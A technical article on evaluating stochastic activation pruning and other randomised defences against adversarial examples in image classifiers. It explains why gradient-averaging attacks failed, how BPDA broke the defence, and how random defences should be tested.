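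        h[i] = ReLU(a[i])
        v    = prune(h[i])              # fresh random draws
    loss = cross_entropy(W[out] · v, y)

backward pass, without pruning
    g = gradient of the loss with respect to v
    for each hidden layer i, from last to first:
        # prune() is skipped: g passes through unchanged
        g = g where a[i] > 0, and 0 elsewhere
        g = transpose(W[i]) · g

update
    x = x + α · sign(g)
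    clip x to within ε of x0, and to the range 0 to 1
```

The result differs from the undefended model's gradient because the loss comes from the pruned network's output and the pruned run determines which ReLU units are active. The loss and the active units still vary from run to run, so an attacker can also average g over several runs.

The four-activation layer from earlier sections, with values 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, shows what changes in the backward pass. Suppose the third activation is pruned, the other three survive, and the gradient arriving from the next layer is (1, −2, 3, −1). An ordinary backward pass gives one of two results, depending on whether the attack code differentiates the keep probability q or treats it as a constant.

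| Activation h | Gradient arriving | Ordinary, q differentiated | Ordinary, q constant | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −1.21 | −2.63 | −2 |
| 2 (pruned) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.44 | −2.91 | −1 |

The column for a differentiated q assumes that the sum of the activations is fixed, a simplification dropped below. BPDA keeps the third entry, the largest of the four, which both ordinary versions lose because that activation happened to be pruned.

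With this change, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 fell to 0.1% (±0.05 points). Almost every image therefore had an adversarial example within the budget, and the direct attack had failed because its gradients did not lead to one.

### What averaging leaves out

Dhillon and Carlini say only that SAP's randomness made the optimisation difficult. SAP's formulas suggest a more specific explanation, which fits the results but is untested.

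Let a mask be one pattern of surviving activations across the network. The expected loss is a sum over all possible masks, each weighted by its probability:

E[L] = Σ P(mask | x) · L(mask, x)

The image x appears in both factors, because SAP computes its probabilities from the activations. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

∇E[L] = E[∇L] + E[L · ∇log P(mask | x)]

The first term, called the pathwise term, measures how the loss changes while the mask stays the same. The second, called the score-function term, measures how the masks become more or less likely, and uses the fact that ∇P = P · ∇log P. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the two-term formula for any calculation in which the same input sets both the probabilities and the outcome.

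Gradient averaging estimates only the pathwise term of the gradient. The other term is zero if a defence's random choices don't depend on the image, but SAP's do, so the term is generally not zero for SAP.

In the earlier example, where the loss is 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, averaging gave a slope of zero. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) studies the same case as a coin flip and traces the missing slope to rare large changes. If x rises by a tiny amount, very few runs change from 0 to 1, but those few account for the whole rise in the mean.

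A weak activation in SAP behaves similarly. If it survives pruning, its value is close to Σ|h|/r whatever its original size, so increasing it barely changes its value on that run. The increase mostly raises its chance of surviving, which the pathwise term does not include.

### The bias in one layer

Take a single positive activation h. It survives with probability q and then has the value h/q. Let q′ be the derivative of q with respect to h, with the layer's total Σ|h| held fixed for now. On a run where the activation survives, the derivative of its output is

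1/q − h·q′/q²

On all other runs it is zero. Multiplying by the probability of survival gives the average:

1 − h·q′/q

But SAP's scaling keeps the expected output equal to h, so the true derivative of the expected output is 1. The missing part, h·q′/q, is the score-function term. It arises because raising h increases the survival probability at the rate q′, and each extra survival adds h/q to the output.

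For the activation of 4 with four draws, q is 0.87 and q′ is 0.086, so the missing part is 4 × 0.086 / 0.87, or about 0.40. The next table gives the averaged derivative for all four activations at the recommended number of draws (r = 4) and at the doubled number used in the faulty copy (r = 8).

| Activation h | True derivative | Averaged, r = 4 | Averaged, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
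| 3 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The derivatives weaken the attack because they are too small by different factors. If the factor were the same for all of them, it would do no harm, because PGD uses only the sign of the final gradient. At r = 4, the averaged gradient gives the strongest activation about four times as much weight as the weakest, although both should count equally. At r = 8, the ratio is 2.8. The distortion recurs at every pruned layer during backpropagation to the image.

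The total Σ|h| adds another error. Raising one activation raises the total, which lowers the chance that each of the others survives and enlarges them when they do. These two effects cancel in the expected output, but the averaged gradient includes only the enlargement. Write gⱼ for the gradient arriving at activation j, and bⱼ for its missing part h·q′/q. If everything after the layer is linear, the averaged gradient for activation j is

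(1 − bⱼ) gⱼ + Σ pₖ bₖ gₖ

where the sum runs over the whole layer. The second part is the same number for every active unit, whatever that unit's own effect on the loss.

This can reverse a sign. Suppose the next layer adds the first three activations and subtracts the fourth, so that g is (1, 1, 1, −1). Raising the fourth activation should lower the result at a rate of 1. The averaged gradient for that activation is +0.22 with r = 4 and −0.22 with r = 8. Averaging more runs at r = 4 therefore makes an attacker more certain of the wrong direction, while the same method works on the milder copy with r = 8. These weights were chosen to produce a reversal. In a large layer with weights of both signs, much of the shared part would cancel.

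The averaged gradient is exact for changes that scale all the activations together, because they leave every sampling probability unchanged and the score-function term is therefore zero. The error affects only changes in the activations relative to one another, but an attacker needs those to change the predicted class.

### If the keep probability counts as a constant

An attack program may instead compute q on the forward pass and treat it as a constant on the backward pass. The derivative is then 1/q when the activation survives and zero otherwise, which averages to exactly 1. This removes the bias if everything after the layer is linear.

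It is unclear whether the gradient-averaging attacks treated q as a constant or differentiated it. Either could have caused the exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues had to fix. In the earlier example of an activation of 0.0001 in a layer whose total is 10, a constant q multiplies a survivor's gradient by about 25,000. If q is differentiated, two terms of about that size nearly cancel and leave roughly 0.4. But standard 32-bit arithmetic can easily get q wrong by 0.3% here, which would change the difference by about 75, far more than its correct value.

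With a constant q, the problem is noise in the gradient. An activation of 0.01 in the same layer survives in only 0.4% of runs, and when it does, its gradient is multiplied by 250. The noise grows with depth. If each of the 19 ReLU layers in a ResNet-20 keeps a given activation with probability 0.63, a path through all 19 stays intact in about one run in 6,100, and when it does, the gradient along it is multiplied by 6,100. With twice as many draws, the keep probability is 0.86 and the multiplier drops to 16. These numbers exaggerate the noise in the full gradient, because it sums over a vast number of paths and the network's shortcuts bypass many of the layers.

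A long attack may not average out this kind of noise. Suppose raising one pixel value lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5 through a strong activation that always survives, and raises it at a rate of 1 through the activation of 0.01. The net effect is +0.5, so the attacker should raise the pixel value. But in 96% of ten-run averages the weak activation never survives, so the average gradient is −0.5 and the attacker lowers the value. In the other 4% the average is large and positive, but PGD uses only its sign, so that step is no bigger than the others. The pixel value therefore moves the wrong way on 96% of steps, so 10,000 steps give the same result as 100.

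Averaging 1,000 runs per step would usually give the right sign. Capping very large gradients would not help, because the average is correct only with the rare large values included, and capping them would replace the noise with bias again.

### Why the substitute does better

BPDA avoids both problems at a single layer. SAP's expected output equals its input, so the derivative of the expected output is 1 for each activation, and the identity function is the natural substitute for SAP on the backward pass. The resulting gradient has no factor of 1/q to add noise and does not leave out a score-function term.

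Non-linear layers remove this exactness, but they harm ordinary averaging more. The unit described earlier computes ReLU(h₁ − 2h₃) from the same four activations. With four draws, it is active in 38% of runs, and only when h₁ survives and h₃ does not. One can calculate the exact derivatives of its expected output and compare them with the average each method would approach as the number of runs grows.

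| Derivative of the unit's expected output | With respect to h₁ | With respect to h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.57 | −0.64 |
| Averaging, q differentiated | 0.34 | +0.07 |
| Averaging, q constant | 0.44 | 0 |
| BPDA | 0.38 | −0.77 |

Raising h₃ lowers the unit's expected output, mainly because h₃ then survives more often and switches the unit off. Ordinary backpropagation misses this effect because h₃ has been pruned whenever the unit is active, so the only gradient that reaches it is a small one of the wrong sign through the layer's total. Treating q as constant does not help, because the unit is non-linear. BPDA passes a gradient to h₃ even when h₃ is pruned, and gets the signs of both gradients right and their sizes roughly right.

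So BPDA is also biased, but here its bias is much smaller than that of averaging. Arya and colleagues similarly describe the straight-through estimator in general as biased but successful in practice. They derive it by simplifying their own exact method.

An attacker could also estimate the missing score-function term to get an unbiased gradient. Estimating it requires only the loss on each run and the derivative of the mask's log-probability, but Schulman and colleagues point out that its variance is usually higher than the pathwise term's and often grows with the number of random variables. The ResNet-20 has about 188,000 activations after its ReLU layers, so SAP at r = m makes about that many draws per run.

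Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss reduces the variance of the score-function estimate without changing its mean. Suppose a fair coin adds 1 to a loss of 10 when it lands heads. The estimate of the derivative with respect to the probability of heads is then 22 on heads and −20 on tails. These average to 1, the correct value. With a baseline of 10.5, the estimate is exactly 1 on every flip. No single constant would work so well for 188,000 draws, while BPDA gets a useful direction from one forward and one backward pass.

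### When BPDA makes an attack worse

In a footnote, Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA often weakens attacks. An attacker who replaces a good gradient with an approximation usually loses information.

This happened on the version of BaRT with only differentiable image changes. Attacks that used small neural networks as substitutes for the changes left 65.3% accuracy, while attacks that used exact gradients left 26.1%. When Sitawarin and colleagues treated every change as the identity, accuracy was 41.3%, so the trained substitutes worked less well than pretending that the changes did nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of these networks depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away in any direction, but a random crop can move the content of a 224-pixel-wide image much further.

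The identity suits SAP better than BaRT because BaRT can crop the image. A crop moves pixels, so passing the gradient back unchanged assigns it to the wrong pixels in the original image. SAP leaves every activation in its place and, on average, at its original value.

Some changes in the full version of BaRT have no usable derivative, so the attacker has to use substitutes for them. Accuracy was 52.3% when the attack used substitutes for nearly all the changes, but fell to 25.2% when it used them only where there was no usable derivative and computed exact gradients everywhere else. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* likewise suggests using BPDA to replace only the reconstruction step in a defence that masks random parts of an image and reconstructs them, because the masking is differentiable. Dhillon and Carlini's attack on SAP also replaced only the pruning and differentiated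 the rest of the network as usual.

Even a mathematically justified approximation of the gradient can make a defence look stronger than it is. DiffPure cleans images with a diffusion model. Its original evaluation saved memory by approximating the gradient through the many cleaning steps, and reported 70.6% accuracy at ε = 8/255. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* computes the exact gradient by storing the intermediate images and recalculating each step during the backward pass. Its attack reduced accuracy to 42.8% when the defence averaged 50 runs. DiffPure's random noise does not depend on the image, so its exact gradients have no missing term and averaging them is sound.

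### How to tell bias from noise

BPDA's success does not show why averaging failed, because BPDA removes both the bias from q and the noise from 1/q. It may also have helped by smoothing out bumps in the loss where the direct attack got stuck.

An experimenter could separate bias from noise by computing the keep probabilities q once for each test image, before altering it, and using those values throughout the attack. The masks would be about as random as before but would no longer depend on the attacker's changes, so averaging would estimate the exact gradient of the expected loss. If the direct attack then succeeded on nearly every image, the masks' dependence on the image was the main obstacle. If it still succeeded on less than 50% of images, the cause would be noise or the shape of the loss, and the experimenter could tell which by raising the number of runs per step from ten to 1,000.

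A second test would measure the bias directly on a network small enough for millions of runs. The experimenter would estimate the true gradient of the expected loss by shifting the image slightly in each direction and comparing the average losses. Arya and colleagues warn that if the two sets of runs use independent random numbers, the variance of this estimate grows without limit as the shift shrinks, so both sets should use the same ones. The experimenter would then measure the angle between the true gradient and the averaged one. If the angle shrank towards zero as the number of runs grew, the problem was noise, but if it levelled off above zero, the averaged gradient was biased.

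## How much robustness was left?

At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of ε = 0.031, SAP had no useful robustness left. BPDA cut its accuracy to 0.1%, while random guessing among ten classes would get 10% and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training keeps 47% at the same limit. SAP also lowers accuracy on unaltered images by several points.

The table shows the main results. Dhillon and colleagues tested the original defence, Athalye and colleagues tested the weakened copy, and Dhillon and Carlini tested the corrected version.

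| Attack | Version of SAP | Budget ε | Result | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, ten gradients averaged per step | Original | 0.016 | 76.7% accuracy | Yes, but the attack was weak |
| Iterative transfer attack | Original | 0.016 | 50.8% accuracy | Yes, as an upper limit |
| PGD with gradient averaging | Weakened copy | 0.015 | 9% accuracy | Only for the copy |
| PGD with gradient averaging | Weakened copy | 0.031 | 0% accuracy | Only for the copy |
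| PGD with gradient averaging | Corrected | 0.031 | Below 50% targeted success | Yes, this attack mostly fails |
| Transfer attack | Corrected | 0.031 | 70% targeted success | Yes |
| BPDA | Corrected | 0.031 | 0.1% accuracy | Yes |

The result in the last row also applies to larger budgets, since they allow every change that 0.031 does. Below 0.031, the table gives only upper limits on the real defence's robustness.

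### Cases without a strong test

Dhillon and Carlini ran BPDA at one budget on one dataset. No later test has come to light that extends it to any of these cases:

- Smaller budgets. On examples transferred from the undefended model, SAP was 8.9 points more accurate than that model at one grey level and 19.8 points more accurate at four. This comparison favours SAP, because the attacker had fitted the examples to the other network. BPDA fits them to SAP and would probably remove the lead at four grey levels, where a strong attack leaves an ordinary network with almost no accuracy. At one grey level the outcome is harder to guess.
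- SAP combined with adversarial training. The reported gains of almost 8 points at 16 and 32 grey levels come from one-step attacks. Similar combinations have done badly under stronger ones. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained network. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The encoded network had trained against a weak attack, which can't explain a failure of SAP, since Dhillon and colleagues added the pruning after training. The likeliest result is that BPDA would leave the combination about as robust as the adversarially trained network by itself.
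- The Atari agents. Their networks also consist of ordinary layers with ReLUs, so an attacker could leave the pruning out of the backward pass in the same way. The attacker can also alter every frame, and so gets many chances to cause a costly mistake in a single game.
- Larger datasets. Dhillon and colleagues did not try SAP on ImageNet. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, which gives small changes more room to add up.
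- Other amounts of pruning. Athalye and colleagues tried several levels on their copy and found similar robustness at each. That result may not carry over to the real defence, on which their attack failed. BPDA has a published result only for r = m.

These gaps mean that the 0.1% figure applies to only one setting, and that a claim about SAP under, say, perturbations of one grey level would need its own test. They give no reason to expect robustness.

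### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have tested their own versions of SAP, though with weak attacks or a mild form of the defence.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, compared SAP with dropout that stays on at test time. They used a small CIFAR-10 network and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded every time on the undefended network, 77.78% of the time with SAP and 43.33% with their dropout defence. All the success rates they list for SAP are multiples of 1/90, which would fit a test of only 90 attacks per setting.

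The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so it should eventually succeed on any classifier. A failure rate of 22% therefore suggests that the search went wrong. Wang and colleagues computed gradients from randomly pruned networks and don't mention averaging them. They attributed dropout's advantage to its more variable gradients, which make adversarial examples harder for an attacker to find. But this describes gradient masking and gives no reason to think that fewer adversarial examples exist.

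A year later, *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, by the same two lead authors, tested SAP and defensive dropout again as baselines, this time using targeted PGD with 100 steps. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 100% of images against both defences.

The reported mean defence rate is the share of attacks that failed, averaged over several perturbation budgets. It was 29.40% with SAP and 29.18% without any defence. The average includes budgets so small that many attacks fail on any network, so neither figure means that 29% of images were safe at a budget of 8/255.

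The paper then tried to deal with the randomness in two ways, by averaging ten gradients per step and by computing the adversarial examples on the plain network with pruning switched off. The two worked about equally well against SAP, although switching the pruning off needs only a tenth as many gradients. Neither improved much on ordinary PGD, because SAP had hardly disturbed the gradients. The gradients' standard deviation was 0.034 with SAP, compared with 0.114 for dropout at a rate of 10% and 0.641 for Gaussian noise.

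This independent result agrees with the erratum, but it is weak evidence about SAP as its designers used it. The pruning was in only one place, between two fully connected layers near the end of the network, whereas Dhillon and colleagues pruned after every ReLU layer. Accuracy on unaltered images went from 79.17% to 79.16%, a difference of one test image, while the original defence lost 6.5 points. The pruning may have been deliberately mild, since the defences in this test were tuned to similar accuracy. The pruned network was almost the same as the plain one, so the test could hardly have detected any benefit.

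Sharma obtained a more favourable result in 2021 by pruning the last two convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. A one-step attack computed on the unpruned network reduced its accuracy to 15.64%. On the same images, fifty random SAP versions averaged 28.2% with as many draws as activations (r = m) and 27.7% with 1.5 times as many. With half as many draws as activations, they averaged 9.08%, which is lower than the unpruned network's accuracy.

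The attack in that test took only one step and never used SAP's outputs or gradients, so 28.2% is a loose upper limit. It is also unclear whether the starting network was adversarially trained. Sharma says it was, but elsewhere in the same paper, under a one-step attack of the same nominal size, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 keeps 42.80% accuracy and an ordinary one keeps 13.26%. The starting network's 15.64% looks much more like the ordinary network's figure. If the starting network was ordinary, adversarial training alone did far better than SAP.

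Recent papers still cite SAP. In *FGAA*, Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) list SAP combined with adversarial training among existing defences, but their review of these defences doesn't mention that SAP was broken. They group it with methods that shrink networks and say that pursuing efficiency often limits how well such methods defend. SAP doesn't fit that description, because averaging its predictions slows classification. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) also lists the SAP paper in its references. There is no known paper from 2025 or 2026 with a new attack on SAP.

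### Does a slower attack count as protection?

Athalye and colleagues don't count extra computing time as robustness, although a defence that attackers can beat might still be worth having if it made every attack take much longer to compute. They consider it meaningless to limit an attack to fewer than several thousand steps.

Slowing down an attack works as a defence only if the attacker can't avoid the slow step. A login system can protect passwords by making each guess take longer, because an attacker who needs billions of guesses then doesn't have enough time. An attacker can avoid the slow step in SAP by computing a transfer attack, which doesn't require running the pruned network.

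BPDA also takes little compute. If a BPDA gradient takes as long as the SAP gradients that Dhillon and colleagues timed, and the attacker uses one per step, 100 steps take about 33 minutes for 512 images on the same hardware, or four seconds per image. Averaging 100 gradients at every step would take 55 hours. Attacks on SAP were therefore slow mostly because they used an unsuitable method.

The defender has to run the network 100 times on every image, including harmless ones, while the attacker needs computation only for the images worth attacking.

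The number of queries matters more when the attacker has no copy of the classifier and must send each query to the defender, who can charge for queries or block suspicious accounts. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a random defence for this setting and tests it with an attack that uses only the classifier's output scores. The attack averages over 1, 5 or 10 queries at each step and stops after 1,000 steps, so it can use up to 10,000 queries per image. It succeeded on almost 80% of images against one earlier random defence and about 70% against two others, but less often against the new defence.

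Such a result measures how well a classifier resists an attack limited to a given number of queries, which can be useful to a company that enforces such a limit. It doesn't show that adversarial examples are rare, and it no longer applies if the weights leak. With SAP, the defender would also have to run the network a million times to answer those 10,000 queries.

### One run, ten runs or an average

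The robustness of a random classifier also depends on how many runs make up an answer. Suppose a single random run still correctly classifies an image altered by an attacker with probability p. The next table shows the chance that the image counts as correctly classified under four rules. The last rule uses a majority vote for simplicity, although SAP averages the outputs.

| Rule | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.95 |
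|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one run | 30% | 60% | 95% |
| Correct at least once in ten runs | 97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Correct on all ten runs | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 60% |
| Correct by majority of 100 runs | about 0% | 97% | about 100% |

An image with p = 0.3 can therefore count as almost entirely safe or completely unsafe, depending on the rule. The rule in the second row favours the defender most. It is the stricter test that the weakened copy failed in 2018.

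Averaging over runs makes correct answers more likely on images that most runs get right, and removes the occasional correct answer on images that most runs get wrong. The 0.1% accuracy for the corrected defence is an averaged figure. A single run of SAP might well do better on the same altered images, because heavy pruning sometimes changes a wrong answer to the right one. Dhillon and Carlini give no single-run figure. But if these occasional correct answers were the only protection, an attacker could get around it by submitting the image again.

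### Attackers who can retry

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies persistent attackers. For example, someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter can send the same file many times and may need the filter to fail only once. If each answer is correct with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that all N answers are correct is pᴺ.

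Suppose the classifier makes a mistake on 5% of tries. The chance of at least one mistake in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

so a classifier that looks 95% reliable fails about two times in three against a moderately patient attacker. After 100 tries, the chance is 99.4%.

Resending the same image can eventually fool a classifier that makes new random draws each time, but it doesn't help against a deterministic one. If 1,000 altered images each have a 5% chance of being misclassified and the defender makes the random draws once and keeps them, about 50 images will fool the classifier, and resending the other 950 changes nothing. With fresh draws every time, about 640 will have worked at least once after 20 tries each. Both versions have the same expected accuracy on the first try. This comparison assumes that the attacker keeps sending the same image, since an attacker who can vary it gets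 new chances against a deterministic classifier too.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the answers into votes of various sizes. The results of larger votes varied less, but at every size, including the 100 copies the designers used, the random version was less robust against retries than a version with fixed noise.

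Averaging predictions should help SAP in the same way and with the same limits. If 95% of single runs are correct, a majority vote over 100 runs is almost never wrong. But if only 60% are correct, the vote is wrong 2.7% of the time, and an attacker who tries 20 times has a 42% chance of succeeding at least once.

A defender could reuse the same random draws so that an attacker gains nothing by retrying. Lucas and colleagues tested how much this weakens a defence against a white-box attacker. Under PGD, randomised smoothing with five or more noisy copies was about equally robust with fixed and fresh noise, and the robustness of a defence based on an energy model also hardly changed. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but only to 83% when it alternated between two. They concluded that most of the robustness in these defences comes from something other than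 randomness. The DiffPure figures are weaker evidence for this than the others, because DiffPure was much less robust to a later attack that used exact gradients.

They did not test SAP. Fixing its random draws would let an attacker with a copy of the network work out which activations survive for any image, so the defender would lose the secrecy that the game-theoretic argument for SAP depends on.

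## How should a random defence be tested today?

In 2018, SAP's designers relied on a direct attack that missed many adversarial examples, and its attackers tested a copy that differed from the real defence. A good test procedure should catch both kinds of mistake. The table lists eight steps and how each would have worked on SAP at the time.

| Step | Failure it catches | Effect in the case of SAP |
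|---|---|---|
| Use the published settings, then compare accuracy on unaltered images | An unfaithful copy | Would have exposed the doubled number of draws |
| Average more gradients until accuracy stops falling | Noisy gradients | Probably would not have broken the real defence |
| Fix the random draws and attack again | Weaknesses hidden by noise | Uncertain, but promising |
| Transfer examples from the undefended model | Misleading gradients | Would have exposed the masking |
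| Leave the random layer out of the backward pass only | Noise and bias from that layer | Would have broken the defence |
| Try an attack that needs no gradients | Useless gradients of any kind | Uncertain |
| Score with the defence's own prediction rule | Results for a different classifier | Would have exposed the missing averaging |
| Count each image under the strongest attack on it | Images that only some attacks fool | Could have lowered the accuracy its designers reported |

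### Checking the copy

A tester should enter every published setting before comparing accuracy on unaltered images with the published figure. If the figures differ, the tester should look for the cause instead of adjusting a setting until they match. Dhillon and Carlini point out that the need for a different setting should have revealed the copying error. Looking for the reason could have led to the missing averaging.

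Two different classifiers can have the same accuracy, so matching accuracy is weak evidence that they are the same. It also helps to compare something inside the network, such as the share of activations that survive pruning, which changes noticeably when the number of draws doubles.

Running the designers' own code avoids most copying errors, but old research code often no longer runs. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 defence papers with public code and could reproduce only 46. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures.

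### Averaging until the result settles

The tester should next increase the number of gradients per step until accuracy stops falling, and try different ways of dividing the same total between steps and draws. Many steps with one draw each are often enough, but Gao and colleagues found an exception when they added strong Gaussian noise to ImageNet pictures. With 1,000 gradients per image, a targeted attack succeeded on 40.3% of images using 100 steps of ten draws, and on 34.8% using 1,000 steps of one draw.

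If accuracy levels off as the attacker averages gradients over more random draws, further draws will not help, but the defence may still be weak. Gradient averaging failed against the corrected SAP, and a tester who stopped there would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all the random outcomes of a diffusion defence can be the wrong goal, because it leaves the attacker with conflicting gradients. Their attack instead concentrates on the outcomes that are easiest to fool.

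### Fixing the random draws

A tester can switch off the randomness by using the same random numbers on every run. This makes the loss repeatable, so the tester can see whether the loss changes smoothly as the image changes. Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers of random defences always provide such a version for testing.

Fixed draws also allow a brute-force check that Lucas and colleagues call a subspace grid-sweep. The tester picks one to six directions in which to alter an image, tries a grid of points along them, and runs PGD restricted to the same directions. Six directions with nine values each give a grid of up to 531,441 points. If the grid contains adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

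Lucas and colleagues tried this on k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defence that keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Among the images for which at least one search method found an adversarial example, a single run of PGD on an undefended network succeeded for 92%, and ten restarts succeeded for all. On the defended network, one run succeeded for 63%, twenty restarts for 91%, and the grid for 95%.

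SAP with fixed random numbers would have a similar problem. A small change to the image shifts the sampling probabilities, so a different activation may survive and the output may jump. The comparison should therefore be informative for SAP too. But it tests the fixed version, and an attacker who knows the random draws has an advantage they would not have against the real defence.

### Going around the random layer

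The transfer attack takes the least work of these tests, and it was already more effective than the direct attack in the SAP paper. It works best when the designers add randomness to an already trained network, as they did with SAP. If they retrain the network, the undefended model may have different weaknesses, so a failed transfer attack is little evidence that the defence works.

The attack that broke SAP left the random layer out of the backward pass only. This technique, BPDA with the identity function, works when the layer changes its input very little on average. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several methods of cleaning images before classification. BPDA with the identity function works fairly well against simple blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an ordinary image. It works much less well against diffusion models, which make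 larger, structured changes even to unaltered images. A tester can measure how much the layer changes ordinary inputs before deciding how much weight to give a failed BPDA attack.

Gradient-free attacks need no backward pass. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports cases in which they worked better than gradient-based attacks because the loss was hard to differentiate. But randomness can hamper them, as it did when ZOO failed on the weakened copy of SAP. They also need a lot of computation against a defence that averages its predictions. NATTACK can try up to 180,000 altered versions of one image, and if SAP averaged 100 runs for each answer, that would take 18 million runs.

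### Scoring the result

The tester should score every attack with the prediction rule the defence uses in practice, and with enough runs to give a stable result. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* repeated an attack on the diffusion defence DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. Accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% when scored with one run per image, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% when scored with 50.

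Poor scoring can make an attack look too strong as well as too weak. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure, was reported to reduce its accuracy to 46.9%. The MEFA paper re-ran the attack and scored the altered images again in new runs, which gave an accuracy of 55.5% with one run per image and 61.6% with 50. It warns against counting an attack as successful as soon as the defence misclassifies an image in one random run during the attack, because it may classify the same image correctly in most later runs.

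Scoring each image by the strongest attack against it carries the same risk. Suppose a defence classifies an altered image correctly on 98% of runs, and the tester checks it once after each of 100 attack steps. The image has only a 13% chance of passing every check. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports very different results for one diffusion defence depending on the measure: average accuracy over the last 50 of 100 steps was 28.1%, the lowest accuracy at any of those steps was 21.9%, and a worst-case estimate was 14.1%.

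To avoid this, the tester can save the altered images from every attack, choose the most damaging one for each original image, and score it on fresh runs. The worst-case figure is still useful for measuring the threat from an attacker who can keep retrying, but the tester should label it that way.

### Why passing a checklist is not enough

Many designers of random defences have claimed that their defences' robustness is genuine because none of the five warning signs of gradient masking appears. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) as a counterexample. PNI adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the amount of noise during adversarial training. Its designers say it shows none of the five signs.

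Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with and without PNI on 100 ImageNet classes. Under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255, the plain network kept 50.9% accuracy and a network with noisy weights kept 60.6%. When they averaged 25 gradients per step, the noisy network fell to 44.5%, more than six points below the plain one. The noisy network still had considerable robustness, but adversarial training could account for it.

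The experiment shows that PNI's apparent benefit came from masking. It is weaker evidence that the five checks were inadequate, because Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report that PNI had passed those checks. Popovic and colleagues also did not report a transfer attack from the plain network to the noisy one, which might have revealed the masking. Athalye and colleagues had said from the start that their list might miss cases, so the criticism applies mainly to those who treated it as complete.

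Popovic and colleagues recommend adding gradient averaging to the existing checks, but concede that even this may not catch everything. Averaging revealed the weakness of PNI but not of the real SAP. Comparison with a transfer attack, which was already one of the checks, did reveal SAP's weakness. A tester needs both checks, but neither can prove that a defence is robust.

A longer list has the same limit. "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examined thirteen published defences and found all of them weaker than claimed, though the designers of nearly all had tested them with attacks meant to be adaptive. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' attacks.

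The eight steps are therefore most useful for finding out why an attack fails. The transfer attack led Dhillon and Carlini to try BPDA. Someone who ran each test only to record a pass or a fail could have missed that connection.

### Attack suites and leaderboards

Standard attack suites make results easier to compare, but they are less reliable against random defences. AutoAttack has a standard version and one called Rand for random classifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites cases in which Rand was less effective than the standard version against diffusion defences. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with gradient averaging succeeded more often than AutoAttack against such defences, and recommended it.

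RobustBench, a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack, began in 2020 with a rule that a classifier must give the same output on every run, so SAP would not have qualified. Researchers still use RobustBench's tools alongside other attacks to test random defences. *NADD* (2026) proposes a new diffusion defence and follows the advice to combine RobustBench with PGD and gradient averaging. The defence's diffusion process has 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients.

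Such tests are slow, so the NADD paper measures accuracy under attack on 512 images instead of the full test set. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error from the choice of images alone is 2.2 points. If two random defences are tested on separate samples of this size, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

### DiffPure: a recent comparison

DiffPure cleans a CIFAR-10 image in about 100 steps, and computing its gradient in the usual way requires storing every intermediate image and calculation. The DiffPure paper instead used the adjoint method, which approximately reconstructs those steps while working backwards, and reported 70.6% accuracy at ε = 8/255.

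The MEFA paper (2026) tested several ways of computing the gradient. Most of its tests used the same 510 images, with 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step. The table shows accuracy when DiffPure averages 50 runs.

| How the attack computes gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method (100 images) | 91.7% |
| BPDA | 86.1% |
| DiffAttack | 61.6% |
| Surrogate with fewer, longer cleaning steps | 50.6% |
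| Exact gradients | 41.8% |

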